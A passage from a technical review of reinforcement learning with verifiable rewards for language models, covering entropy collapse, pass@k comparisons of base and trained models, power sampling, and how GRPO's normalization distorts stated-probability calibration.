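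In the first example, the covariance is 0.0325, so entropy falls from 1.040 by about 0.0325η. Raising the logit of action 1 lowers entropy by 0.0217η, and reducing the logit of action 3 lowers it by another 0.0162η. Raising the logit of action 2 increases entropy by 0.0054η because it moves probability toward a less likely option.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts updates into four cases. Rewarding a likely token or penalizing an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalizing a likely one raises it. A token counts as likely if its probability exceeds e^(−H), which is 0.35 in the example.

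Falling entropy mildly supports the value reading. If training follows these formulas, entropy falls when the model's likely actions tend to be better than average, so a steady fall is partial evidence that its probabilities order actions by value. But the covariance can be positive even when the order is partly wrong. For the three steps with success rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 0, it is 0.028, although the best step is only an eighth as likely as the most likely step and no more likely than the one that never succeeds. The same update also widens probability gaps between equally good actions, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to the difference in success rate.

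### Measured covariance

Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They treated each whole response as one action and averaged its log-probability over its tokens. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled the curve of the fall in entropy. Both were large at the start and then settled at a lower level.

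This suggests that, among responses to the same prompt, the more probable ones were more often correct. That is closer than an AUROC computed across questions to the ordering of steps that the value reading requires, though it concerns complete solutions. The covariance was also higher for easier prompts than for harder ones, so probability may be less informative about correctness on hard problems. But covariance also depends on how spread out the log-probabilities are, so it could be lower on hard prompts, or fall during training, even if probability ranked the responses just as well.

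Cui and colleagues take the high early covariance as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated. Covariance can't establish calibration, because adding a constant to every log-probability doesn't change their covariance with the logit changes.

Two later tests of the covariance formula seem to contradict each other. Hao and colleagues compared its estimates with measured changes in entropy during GRPO training of three models. The rank correlation was only 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula, which treats each token's context separately. They attribute the weak correlation to the covariance formula's assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026), the covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, with a rank correlation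 of 0.986.

Yu and colleagues calculated the covariance over the full vocabulary from the actual logit changes, whereas the estimate that performed poorly infers those changes from the advantages. Their calculation tests the first formula, −Cov(ln π, Δz), which is close to a mathematical identity when the changes are small. The link from logits to entropy is therefore well supported, but the link from advantages to logits is only rough. Since only the second link involves correctness, a fall in entropy is weaker evidence about the order of steps than the algebra suggests.

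### Entropy and accuracy during training

Cui and colleagues logged RLVR runs for 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and programming problems. By default, they used no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, those shares had risen to 94% and 93%.

They found that a curve with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relation between validation accuracy R and entropy H in each run:

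R = −a · e^H + b

H is the average entropy per token, so e^H is essentially the branching factor from the previous section. Accuracy rises linearly as the branching factor falls, up to a maximum of b − a when the model is certain of every token. If a were 0.4 and b were 0.9, for example, accuracy would be 24% at an entropy of 0.5, 46% at 0.1 and 50% at zero.

When fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted their accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points on math and 1.2 on programming. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

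Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for performance. The fit doesn't establish that entropy has to fall for accuracy to rise, because accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, and a model that learns to avoid mistakes also becomes more certain. Cui and colleagues limit the result to runs without measures to keep entropy up, and acknowledge that other groups saw different patterns with other models or data.

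Accuracy can rise without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below about 0.37, its level before training. The model ended with an entropy of 0.31 and solved an average of 45.4% of problems across five math benchmarks. With ordinary GRPO, entropy ended at 0.018 and the model solved 45.0%. The base model solved 20.4%, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without the collapse in entropy.

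### Which updates cause the collapse

In GRPO, every token in a response shares the response's advantage, which is positive if the response scored above the average for its prompt. Most tokens that a model samples already had a high probability. Jin and colleagues therefore expected updates with positive advantages to concentrate probability and those with negative advantages to spread it out.

To check, Jin and colleagues trained one model without the negative-advantage tokens and another without the positive ones. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the first and 0.884 in the second. Neither model reached the best accuracy in their runs, averaging 42.3% and 42.7%. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast in entropy when they trained separately on correct and incorrect responses.

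Positive advantages drive the entropy collapse because of what the model usually samples, so they don't necessarily drive it at every fork. In the three-action example, negative updates cause three quarters of the fall in entropy because the wrong action is also unlikely.

Clipping also affects entropy. GRPO can reuse a batch of responses for several updates, and clipping stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has grown by 20% since the batch began. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but one that starts at 0.90 never reaches it because its limit would be 1.08. The limit therefore mainly holds back unlikely tokens in good responses, whose growth would raise entropy. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 28%, entropy ended at 0.539.

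A similar limit on how far probabilities can fall protects unlikely tokens in bad responses, and loosening it lowered entropy slightly, to 0.016. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes both effects mathematically and finds the same directions.

Other settings also affected entropy. Making four updates per batch instead of one reduced final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 but raised average math accuracy only from 44.1% to 45.0%. Training on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000 varied ones reduced entropy to 0.024, with an accuracy of 45.1%. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko et al., 2026) reports that numerical precision, meaning how finely the computer stores numbers, also affects entropy significantly.

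Routine training choices can lead two models with nearly the same accuracy to assign very different probabilities. A probability of 0.99 for a step therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed success rate unless someone has calibrated that model.

### Entropy collapse and overconfidence

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a larger collapse in entropy is associated with worse calibration. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four settings of an entropy term, one of which pushed entropy down, and compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses.

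Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them. This effect was strongest with the setting that pushed entropy down, weaker with ordinary GRPO, and weakest with the two settings that rewarded entropy. Ranking the four runs by the severity of entropy collapse gives a similar order. Jin and colleagues conclude that the effect and entropy collapse may be linked, and that collapse makes a model overconfident and less able to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

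The rise in the probability of incorrect responses is good evidence of growing overconfidence, but the narrower gap is weaker evidence that the ranking got worse. If training divided every response's log-probability by ten, averages of −0.30 for correct responses and −0.50 for incorrect ones would become −0.03 and −0.05. The gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.02, but the AUROC would stay the same. A narrower gap means a worse ranking only if the two distributions also overlap more. The averages are also per token, so they don't measure the probability of a final answer. Jin and colleagues therefore show that low entropy is connected to inflated probabilities in one model, but not how much information about correctness those probabilities retain.

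### Removed errors and lost solutions

A single entropy figure also can't show which options lost probability. If a model has four approaches to a problem, two correct and two wrong, and training removes two of them, the figure doesn't show how many of the removed approaches were correct.

| | Correct 1 | Correct 2 | Wrong 1 | Wrong 2 | Entropy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 50% |
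| Errors removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 100% |
| One of each removed | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |

Entropy halves in both cases, but only one of them is an improvement. Yu and colleagues separate the possibilities by splitting the entropy of complete responses into three parts:

H(response) = H(outcome) + p · H(response | correct) + (1 − p) · H(response | wrong)

Here p is the model's success rate on the problem, and H(outcome) is the uncertainty about whether it will succeed. The first case in the table removes this uncertainty and all the variety among wrong responses, but keeps the variety among correct ones. The second keeps the outcome uncertainty but removes the variety among correct responses and among wrong ones.

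They applied this idea to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained with six RLVR methods on the same 8,000 problems. In every trained model, average token entropy was higher in wrong responses than in correct ones. This could be because the wrong responses came from harder problems, so they repeated the comparison within individual problems, using the 40 to 57 per model that had at least eight correct and eight wrong responses. Wrong responses still had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10.

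Average entropy therefore falls somewhat whenever a model makes fewer mistakes, even if it still chooses among as wide a range of correct solutions. The comparison within problems also favors the weaker versions of the value reading. After RLVR, these models' uncertainty while writing a response still gave some indication of whether it would fail, except in the two models trained with GTPO, a method that drove entropy close to zero.

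The trained models' correct solutions were also less varied. Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct responses by main strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy over the groups. The trained models retained 83.7% to 99.9% of the base models' effective number at 3 billion parameters and 85.9% to 96.2% at 7 billion. Even a modest loss can mean a considerable shift in probability. If a base model divided its correct solutions equally between two strategies, retaining 86% would correspond to a split of about 77 to 23.

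GTPO kept the fewest strategies at both sizes, and the methods that kept more tended to solve more problems at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). But entropy did not predict accuracy on a single attempt. The 7-billion-parameter GTPO model solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 71.8% for ordinary GRPO. Small differences between methods may be noise, because the results come from one training run per method and one family of models, and another language model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

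### Two ways to keep entropy up

Clip-Cov, the first remedy from Cui and colleagues, calculates each token's contribution to the covariance, randomly selects a small share of the tokens with high positive contributions, and blocks their updates. A variant called KL-Cov instead puts a KL penalty on the tokens with the largest contributions. According to a summary in *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training library verl, KL-Cov held entropy at more than ten times the level where it plateaued under ordinary GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy across seven math benchmarks was 38.6% with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the corresponding averages were 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%.

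Positive-advantage reweighting, from Jin and colleagues, changes how much the model learns from good responses. In its entropy-guided form, tokens with positive advantages start with a weight of zero, so the model at first learns only from its failures. Raising the weight lowers entropy, so the method adds 0.05 to the weight, up to a maximum of 1, whenever entropy is at or above a target of 0.2, and subtracts 0.05 when entropy is below the target.

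They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of the two approaches and with a third method that gives larger advantages to tokens where the model is uncertain. All the training problems were mathematical, so the programming test LiveCodeBench measures how well the gains transfer.

| | Final entropy | Five math benchmarks | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% |
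| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 7.6% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 6.9% |
| Larger advantages where uncertain | 0.017 | 45.5% | 11.8% |

In this comparison, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov raised entropy about as intended but didn't improve average math accuracy. Reweighting scored highest, but the method that increases the advantages of high-entropy tokens came within 0.2 percentage points of it with less than a tenth of the entropy. Hao and colleagues explain that this method fails to preserve entropy because high-entropy tokens cause larger entropy changes in either direction, so increasing their advantages speeds up a decline that has already begun.

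Programming accuracy was much lower in the three models with higher entropy. One likely reason is that Jin and colleagues sampled every test response at a temperature of 1, so any probability left on poor tokens led to some mistakes. A lower temperature might have reduced the difference.

Clip-Cov doesn't always keep entropy high either. Among Yu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models, the Clip-Cov model had the highest average accuracy but one of the lowest final entropies. Their 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run broke down late in training. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses ran to the length limit without giving an answer. Almost every response then failed, which left few differences in reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, also describes a Clip-Cov run that did well early, before its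 response length collapsed. In a comparison run without Clip-Cov, entropy remained high while accuracy swung up and down.

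## Repeated sampling from base and RL-trained models

A fall in entropy doesn't show whether training removed wrong solutions or right ones, so researchers compare many sampled solutions to the same problems from a base model and its RL-trained version. Several groups have concluded from such experiments that RLVR mostly sharpens the base model, meaning that it makes the solutions the base model already favored more likely and the rest less likely. If they are right, a trained model's probabilities largely exaggerate the base model's and contain little new information about which steps succeed.

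### Pass@k and why the curves cross

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw a larger number n of samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k samples picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

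pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 3 of 256 samples are correct, the estimate for k = 64 is 0.58. The score on a benchmark is the average of these estimates over its problems.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and a trained model always solves six of them and never solves the other four.

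| | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 18 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 34% | 60% | 96% |
| Trained model | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model scores far better at k = 1, but the base model matches it at k = 18 and scores much higher by k = 64. At k = 1, the score is the model's average success rate. At large k, it approaches the share of problems that the model has any realistic chance of solving. Training can raise the average success rate while lowering this share.

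### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by RLVR without any supervised tuning first. The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Programming and visual mathematics showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already had some tuning.

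In one of the study's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model almost always solved and the number it never solved in the samples drawn, while reducing the number it solved occasionally. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version could solve.

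The ideal KL-penalized policy has a higher success rate than the reference model on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves, so the losses on hard problems are a departure from the training objective's optimum. The small number of attempts during training may partly explain them. Yue and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem in their runs. At a success rate of 5%, all eight are wrong 66% of the time, and GRPO then gives every solution an advantage of zero. The model learns nothing from that problem, while updates from easier problems still change the parameters it uses to solve the hard one. With 32 samples, the chance that all are wrong falls to 19%. When Yue and colleagues made this change, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

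Entropy collapse doesn't fully explain the crossing either. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to where it started, left pass@1 about the same but, surprisingly, made pass@128 much lower.

They also tested whether the trained model's solutions were new. For two AIME24 problems, they took 16 responses from each model and calculated their perplexity under the base model (e raised to the average negative log-probability per token). Low perplexity means that the base model gives the text a high probability. The trained model's responses had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own responses, as expected from sharpening. However, two problems are a small sample, and an average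 over tokens can hide a single improbable step on which a solution depends.

Some kinds of training can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, scored clearly higher than the base model at every k.

### Fewer distinct solutions, right and wrong

Pass@k counts successes regardless of how different they are. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, also counted distinct solutions. They drew 256 samples per problem from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, separated the correct samples from the incorrect ones, and grouped similar texts in each set. They measured similarity by overlap in short character sequences, so two wordings of the same argument may count as different solutions.

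RLVR greatly reduced the number of distinct incorrect solutions and also reduced the number of distinct correct ones. The drop in incorrect solutions is partly automatic, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong samples to group. The drop in distinct correct solutions is more informative, because the models generally produced more correct samples after RLVR. Supervised tuning on a stronger model's reasoning instead added distinct correct solutions and left most of the incorrect ones in place. Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised tuning removed much of a model's diversity, but they compared final answers after removing the reasoning, so both results can be true.

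In a second analysis, which comes closer to measuring candidate steps, Matsutani and colleagues split the responses into sentences, grouped the sentences by meaning into 2,000 clusters, and ranked the clusters by how often each model used them. Frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank, and RLVR made the decline about 2.5 times as steep. For example, if the hundredth most common cluster was 37% as frequent as the most common one before RLVR, the cluster at that rank would be 8% as frequent afterward. Supervised tuning flattened the decline to about a third of its original rate. RLVR therefore seems to concentrate reasoning on fewer kinds of steps, though the ranking doesn't show whether those steps succeed more often than the ones the model stopped using.

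### Sharpening whole solutions can reorder steps

If RLVR only sharpens the base model, it should be possible to get a similar effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability of each complete solution to a power α and rescales:

p_α(solution) = p(solution)^α / Σ p(other solution)^α

The sum covers all possible solutions. With α above 1, probability shifts from improbable solutions to probable ones. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it acts on one token at a time, before the rest of the solution exists. The two methods can even differ in which step they make more probable.

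Suppose step A leads to three possible solutions with probabilities of 0.2 each, and step B leads to one with a probability of 0.4.

| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Temperature halved at the step | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Whole solutions squared | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Halving the temperature squares the steps' probabilities, giving 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, which increases A's lead. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions instead gives A a total of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 and B a total of 0.16. After rescaling, B rises from 40% to 57% and overtakes A, even though the order of the four solutions hasn't changed.

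In general, the power distribution gives a step the weight

p(step)^α · Σ p(continuation | step)^α

For α = 2, the sum is the collision probability of the continuations, which is 1/3 after A and 1 after B. Sharpening therefore raises a step's relative probability when one dominant solution follows it and lowers it when several solutions share the probability. The formula doesn't depend on correctness, so sharpening puts B first even if its one solution is wrong and all three solutions after A are right. It corrects the order if B's solution is right and A's are all wrong.

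This differs from the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, which preserves the relative probabilities of correct solutions. If all four solutions were correct, that optimum would leave the steps at 0.60 and 0.40.

### Sampling from the power distribution

Nobody can calculate the power distribution for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard algorithm that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts. It builds a solution in blocks of 192 tokens:

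1. The base model writes the next block at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the base model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm accepts the new version with probability R, or always if R is above 1. Otherwise it keeps the old version.
4. After ten attempts at rewriting, it moves on to the next block.

The ratio is

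R = [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)]

where q is the chance of proposing one version when starting from the other. If the base model wrote its rewrites at a temperature of 1, R would reduce to (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1). With α = 4, the value that worked best on reasoning problems, the algorithm would then accept a rewrite half as probable as the old version one time in eight. Rewriting at a temperature of 1/4 already favors likely tokens, so R only has to correct for what low-temperature sampling misses. The procedure needs no checker or training, but on MATH500 it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

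Karan and Du compared it with GRPO models trained on the MATH problem set. HumanEval's programming problems lie outside that training.

| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
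| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For both Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH500 without changing any parameters. Low-temperature sampling alone achieved 67% of that gain on the math model and 54% on the general one. The Phi results are weaker evidence about sharpening because GRPO barely improved that model, even on MATH500, which has the same kind of problems as the training data.

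The gains support a weak form of the value reading for base models. Favoring a model's more probable solutions raises accuracy only if those solutions are right more often on average. Power sampling beat low temperature in all six comparisons in the table, which suggests that the reordering usually helps and that steps followed by one dominant solution tend to be better. Karan and Du's explanation is that some tokens are likely when sampled but lead only to improbable continuations, and that reasoning often goes wrong at these tokens.

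On problems where the base model favors a wrong solution, sharpening instead increases that solution's advantage over the right one. If the most probable wrong solution has a probability of 0.30 and the only right one has 0.05, the wrong one is 6 times as likely. With α = 4, it becomes 1,296 times as likely. The trained model would then almost never solve a problem that the base model solved once in 20 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues observed.

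The GRPO model's solutions on MATH500 were heavily concentrated among the base model's most probable solutions, which agrees with the perplexity test on a larger set of problems. Power sampling kept more variety. It beat GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at high k, so sharpening doesn't have to reduce coverage. However, ten rewrites per block may leave samples far from the true power distribution, and exact sampling might have lost more solutions. Karan and Du also didn't compare the probabilities of individual steps, so their results don't show whether GRPO reorders steps as the power distribution does.

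### Right answers from unsound reasoning

At large k, a model can raise its pass@k score by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that much of base models' success at large k comes from such answers. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula but counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought are right. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each chain several times.

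One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. Under plain pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to k = 1,024. Its lead was much smaller on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could find sound solutions within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva, perhaps because the training problems had only whole-number answers and included no physics.

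Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME24, leaving out one unclear case, it did so for 5 of 6, and the trained model did so for 4 of 6. These checks show that base models sometimes reason soundly on problems they rarely solve, but the AIME sample is too small to show how often. The automated judging covers many more solutions, but the judge can make mistakes. It also requires complete reasoning, which could penalize a base model that skips steps in an otherwise valid solution.

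Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the unsound half reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so sound solutions earn 0.35 more than that on average and unsound ones 0.35 less. GRPO then makes sound reasoning more probable overall. But an unsound solution that reaches the right answer still earns the full reward, so training reinforces it too.

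The training records show that after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct responses still contained flawed reasoning. So even if the probabilities a model assigns to reasoning steps after RLVR tracked success perfectly, they would reflect the chance of a right answer, including answers reached by luck.

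Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming, where a solution must pass a series of tests. In the conference version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B, trained with RLVR, with the distilled model it started from. The trained model had a higher pass@k on most versions of the LiveCodeBench test, up to k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other programming models. Both results can be true if some training recipes expand the set of solvable problems and others shrink it.

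### Raising pass@1 and pass@32 together

The model that RL starts from may matter as much as the training method. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. From the 4-billion-token checkpoint, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 significantly. The result changed when they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on one worked solution per problem. The fine-tuning raised pass@32, and the RL that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

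They conclude that RL causes sharpening only when it follows supervised tuning, possibly because the model has already seen solutions to the same questions. That can't be true in general, because the math models in Yue and colleagues' comparison had no supervised stage and their base models still overtook them. Their largest k was also only 32. In the example with ten problems, the curves cross at k = 18 if the base model solves each problem 5% of the time, but at k = 92 if it solves each 1% of the time. A test that stops at 32 could therefore miss the crossing for a weak base model.

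Direct RL was also less dependable than the main result suggests, because some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve and the reported gains come from runs that did. It compared less well with supervised tuning on the harder MATH problems until Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of text heavy in math and reasoning to the pretraining data.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL amplifies old abilities or creates new ones depends on what the base model can already do. RL can make complete solutions more frequent if they turn up often enough in the model's samples, but it has nothing to reward if the model can perform each part of a solution and never combines them. In experiments with small models on synthetic tasks, some checkpoints that performed every part reliably didn't improve under RL. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations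 made substantial gains possible.

Sampling can't show that a solution is absent from the base model. A solution with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear in only about 1% of sets of 1,024 samples. If RL made it common, it would look new even though the base model could already produce it. Qu therefore asks whether a model produces correct solutions often enough for a realistic training run to find them.

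### What pass@k cannot show

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on p, the total probability of all correct solutions. It is the same whether the model puts all of p on one correct solution or divides it among a hundred. To study what pass@k misses in practice, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (*What pass@k Cannot Measure*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems with GRPO and with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples eight solutions and trains with cross-entropy on the shortest correct one.

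| | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Change in token entropy | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Distinct three-word sequences in correct solutions | 43.6% | 51.2% |

GRPO reduced diversity and rejection sampling increased it, but the two models scored almost the same at pass@8 and pass@32. On GSM8K, this could be because both were close to the maximum score. However, the gap between them also shrank with larger k on harder MATH problems, where neither was near the maximum (pass@16 stayed below 67%).

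On the harder problems, GRPO beat rejection sampling at k = 1 and k = 2, but the starting model had the highest estimate at every k. Its lead over GRPO was small enough to be chance. GRPO apparently beat rejection sampling only because it lost less of the starting model's performance, and comparing only the two trained models would have hidden this. All of these results come from one small model, and the diversity measure counts differences in wording as well as in ideas.

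Rath and colleagues' point about solutions also applies to steps. Suppose two models each assign probability 0.8 to one first step and 0.2 to another. In the first model, the likely step succeeds 25% of the time and the unlikely one always succeeds. In the second, the likely step succeeds 50% of the time and the unlikely one never does. Both models solve the problem 40% of the time, so their pass@k is identical at every k, even though only the second assigns the higher probability to the better step.

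## Controlled training experiments on calibration under reasoning RL

Several groups have trained the same model on the same data with different methods, measuring calibration each time, to find out which part of training changes a model's confidence. In some experiments the model writes its confidence as a number, such as "70%", and in others the researchers use the probability of the answer token. These two measures can differ completely. A model that writes "70%" with a probability of 0.99 on those tokens has almost no entropy at that point, but the 70% may still be well calibrated.

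### Stated probabilities under four methods

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict events that are partly random. The model writes a probability that the event will happen, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the stated probability equals the event's true frequency.

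The experiments compared four ways of calculating the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) subtracts the prediction of a separate value network from each reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The fourth method was GRPO without that division.

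The first experiment used a toy model that answered each question with a single token, chosen from 99 that stood for probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. The 10,000 yes-or-no questions belonged to 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes". In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B reasoned in words about whether laboratory results would show that turning down a particular gene strongly affects a given pattern of gene activity in cells, then stated a percentage from 1 to 99. The test used genes that were absent from training.

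| | Toy: ECE | Toy: AUROC | Toy: accuracy | Genes: ECE | Genes: AUROC | Genes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy here only asks whether the stated probability was on the correct side of 0.5, which is why it hardly differs between methods.

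In the toy experiment, GRPO pushed the stated confidence to 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and to 0.01 for every category below it. Categories with rates of 0.55 and 0.95 therefore got the same confidence, and this merging explains the drop in AUROC. If rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, stating the true rates gives an AUROC of 0.83, while stating only these two values gives 0.75. GRPO thus damaged the order of the confidences as well as their size, and temperature scaling cannot restore the order because it maps identical confidences to identical values.

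The loss of order was smaller in the gene experiment. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four models at the training step where the three models not trained with GRPO had their best validation reward. The GRPO model's validation reward had started falling much earlier. They chose this step to see where GRPO converges, so the table doesn't show how well calibrated the GRPO model's best checkpoint was.

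### Why dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates

All predictions in a group are scored against the same observed outcome. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and a group contains two predictions, 0.65 and 0.75.

| Advantage of stating 0.75 | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.072 | −0.168 | −0.0004 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

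Without division, the two predictions score almost the same on average, as they should, since both are 0.05 from the truth. The higher prediction scores better more often, but when it scores worse, the gap is larger. Division makes every gap the same size, so only how often each prediction scores better matters, and the higher prediction gets a much better average.

The same thing happens in general. Let the predictions cluster around a value m with a small spread s, and take one that lies d above m. If the event happens, this prediction earns about d/m more than average, and the standard deviation of the rewards is about s/m. If the event doesn't happen, it earns about d/(1 − m) less, and the standard deviation is about s/(1 − m). With a true frequency of p, the expected advantage is

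without division: p · d/m − (1 − p) · d/(1 − m) = d · (p − m) / (m(1 − m))

with division: p · d/s − (1 − p) · d/s = d · (2p − 1) / s

The upper expression changes sign at m = p, so training settles at the true frequency. The lower one doesn't contain m, so for any event that happens more than half the time, it pushes the predictions up to the highest available number. This simplifies a formula that Bereket and Leskovec derive, which divides each outcome's contribution by its own standard deviation. They found the same bias in the advantages when they replaced the logarithm with squared error. Changing how strictly training clipped its updates made no difference.

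In ordinary RLVR on math problems, by contrast, the correct answer is fixed and each response in a group is right or wrong individually, so the division multiplies all the advantages for a problem by the same positive number. This changes how much each problem counts, but not which responses training favours. The most likely cause of overconfidence in models trained this way is the objective, which favours always giving the best guess.

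### Supervised tuning compared with GRPO

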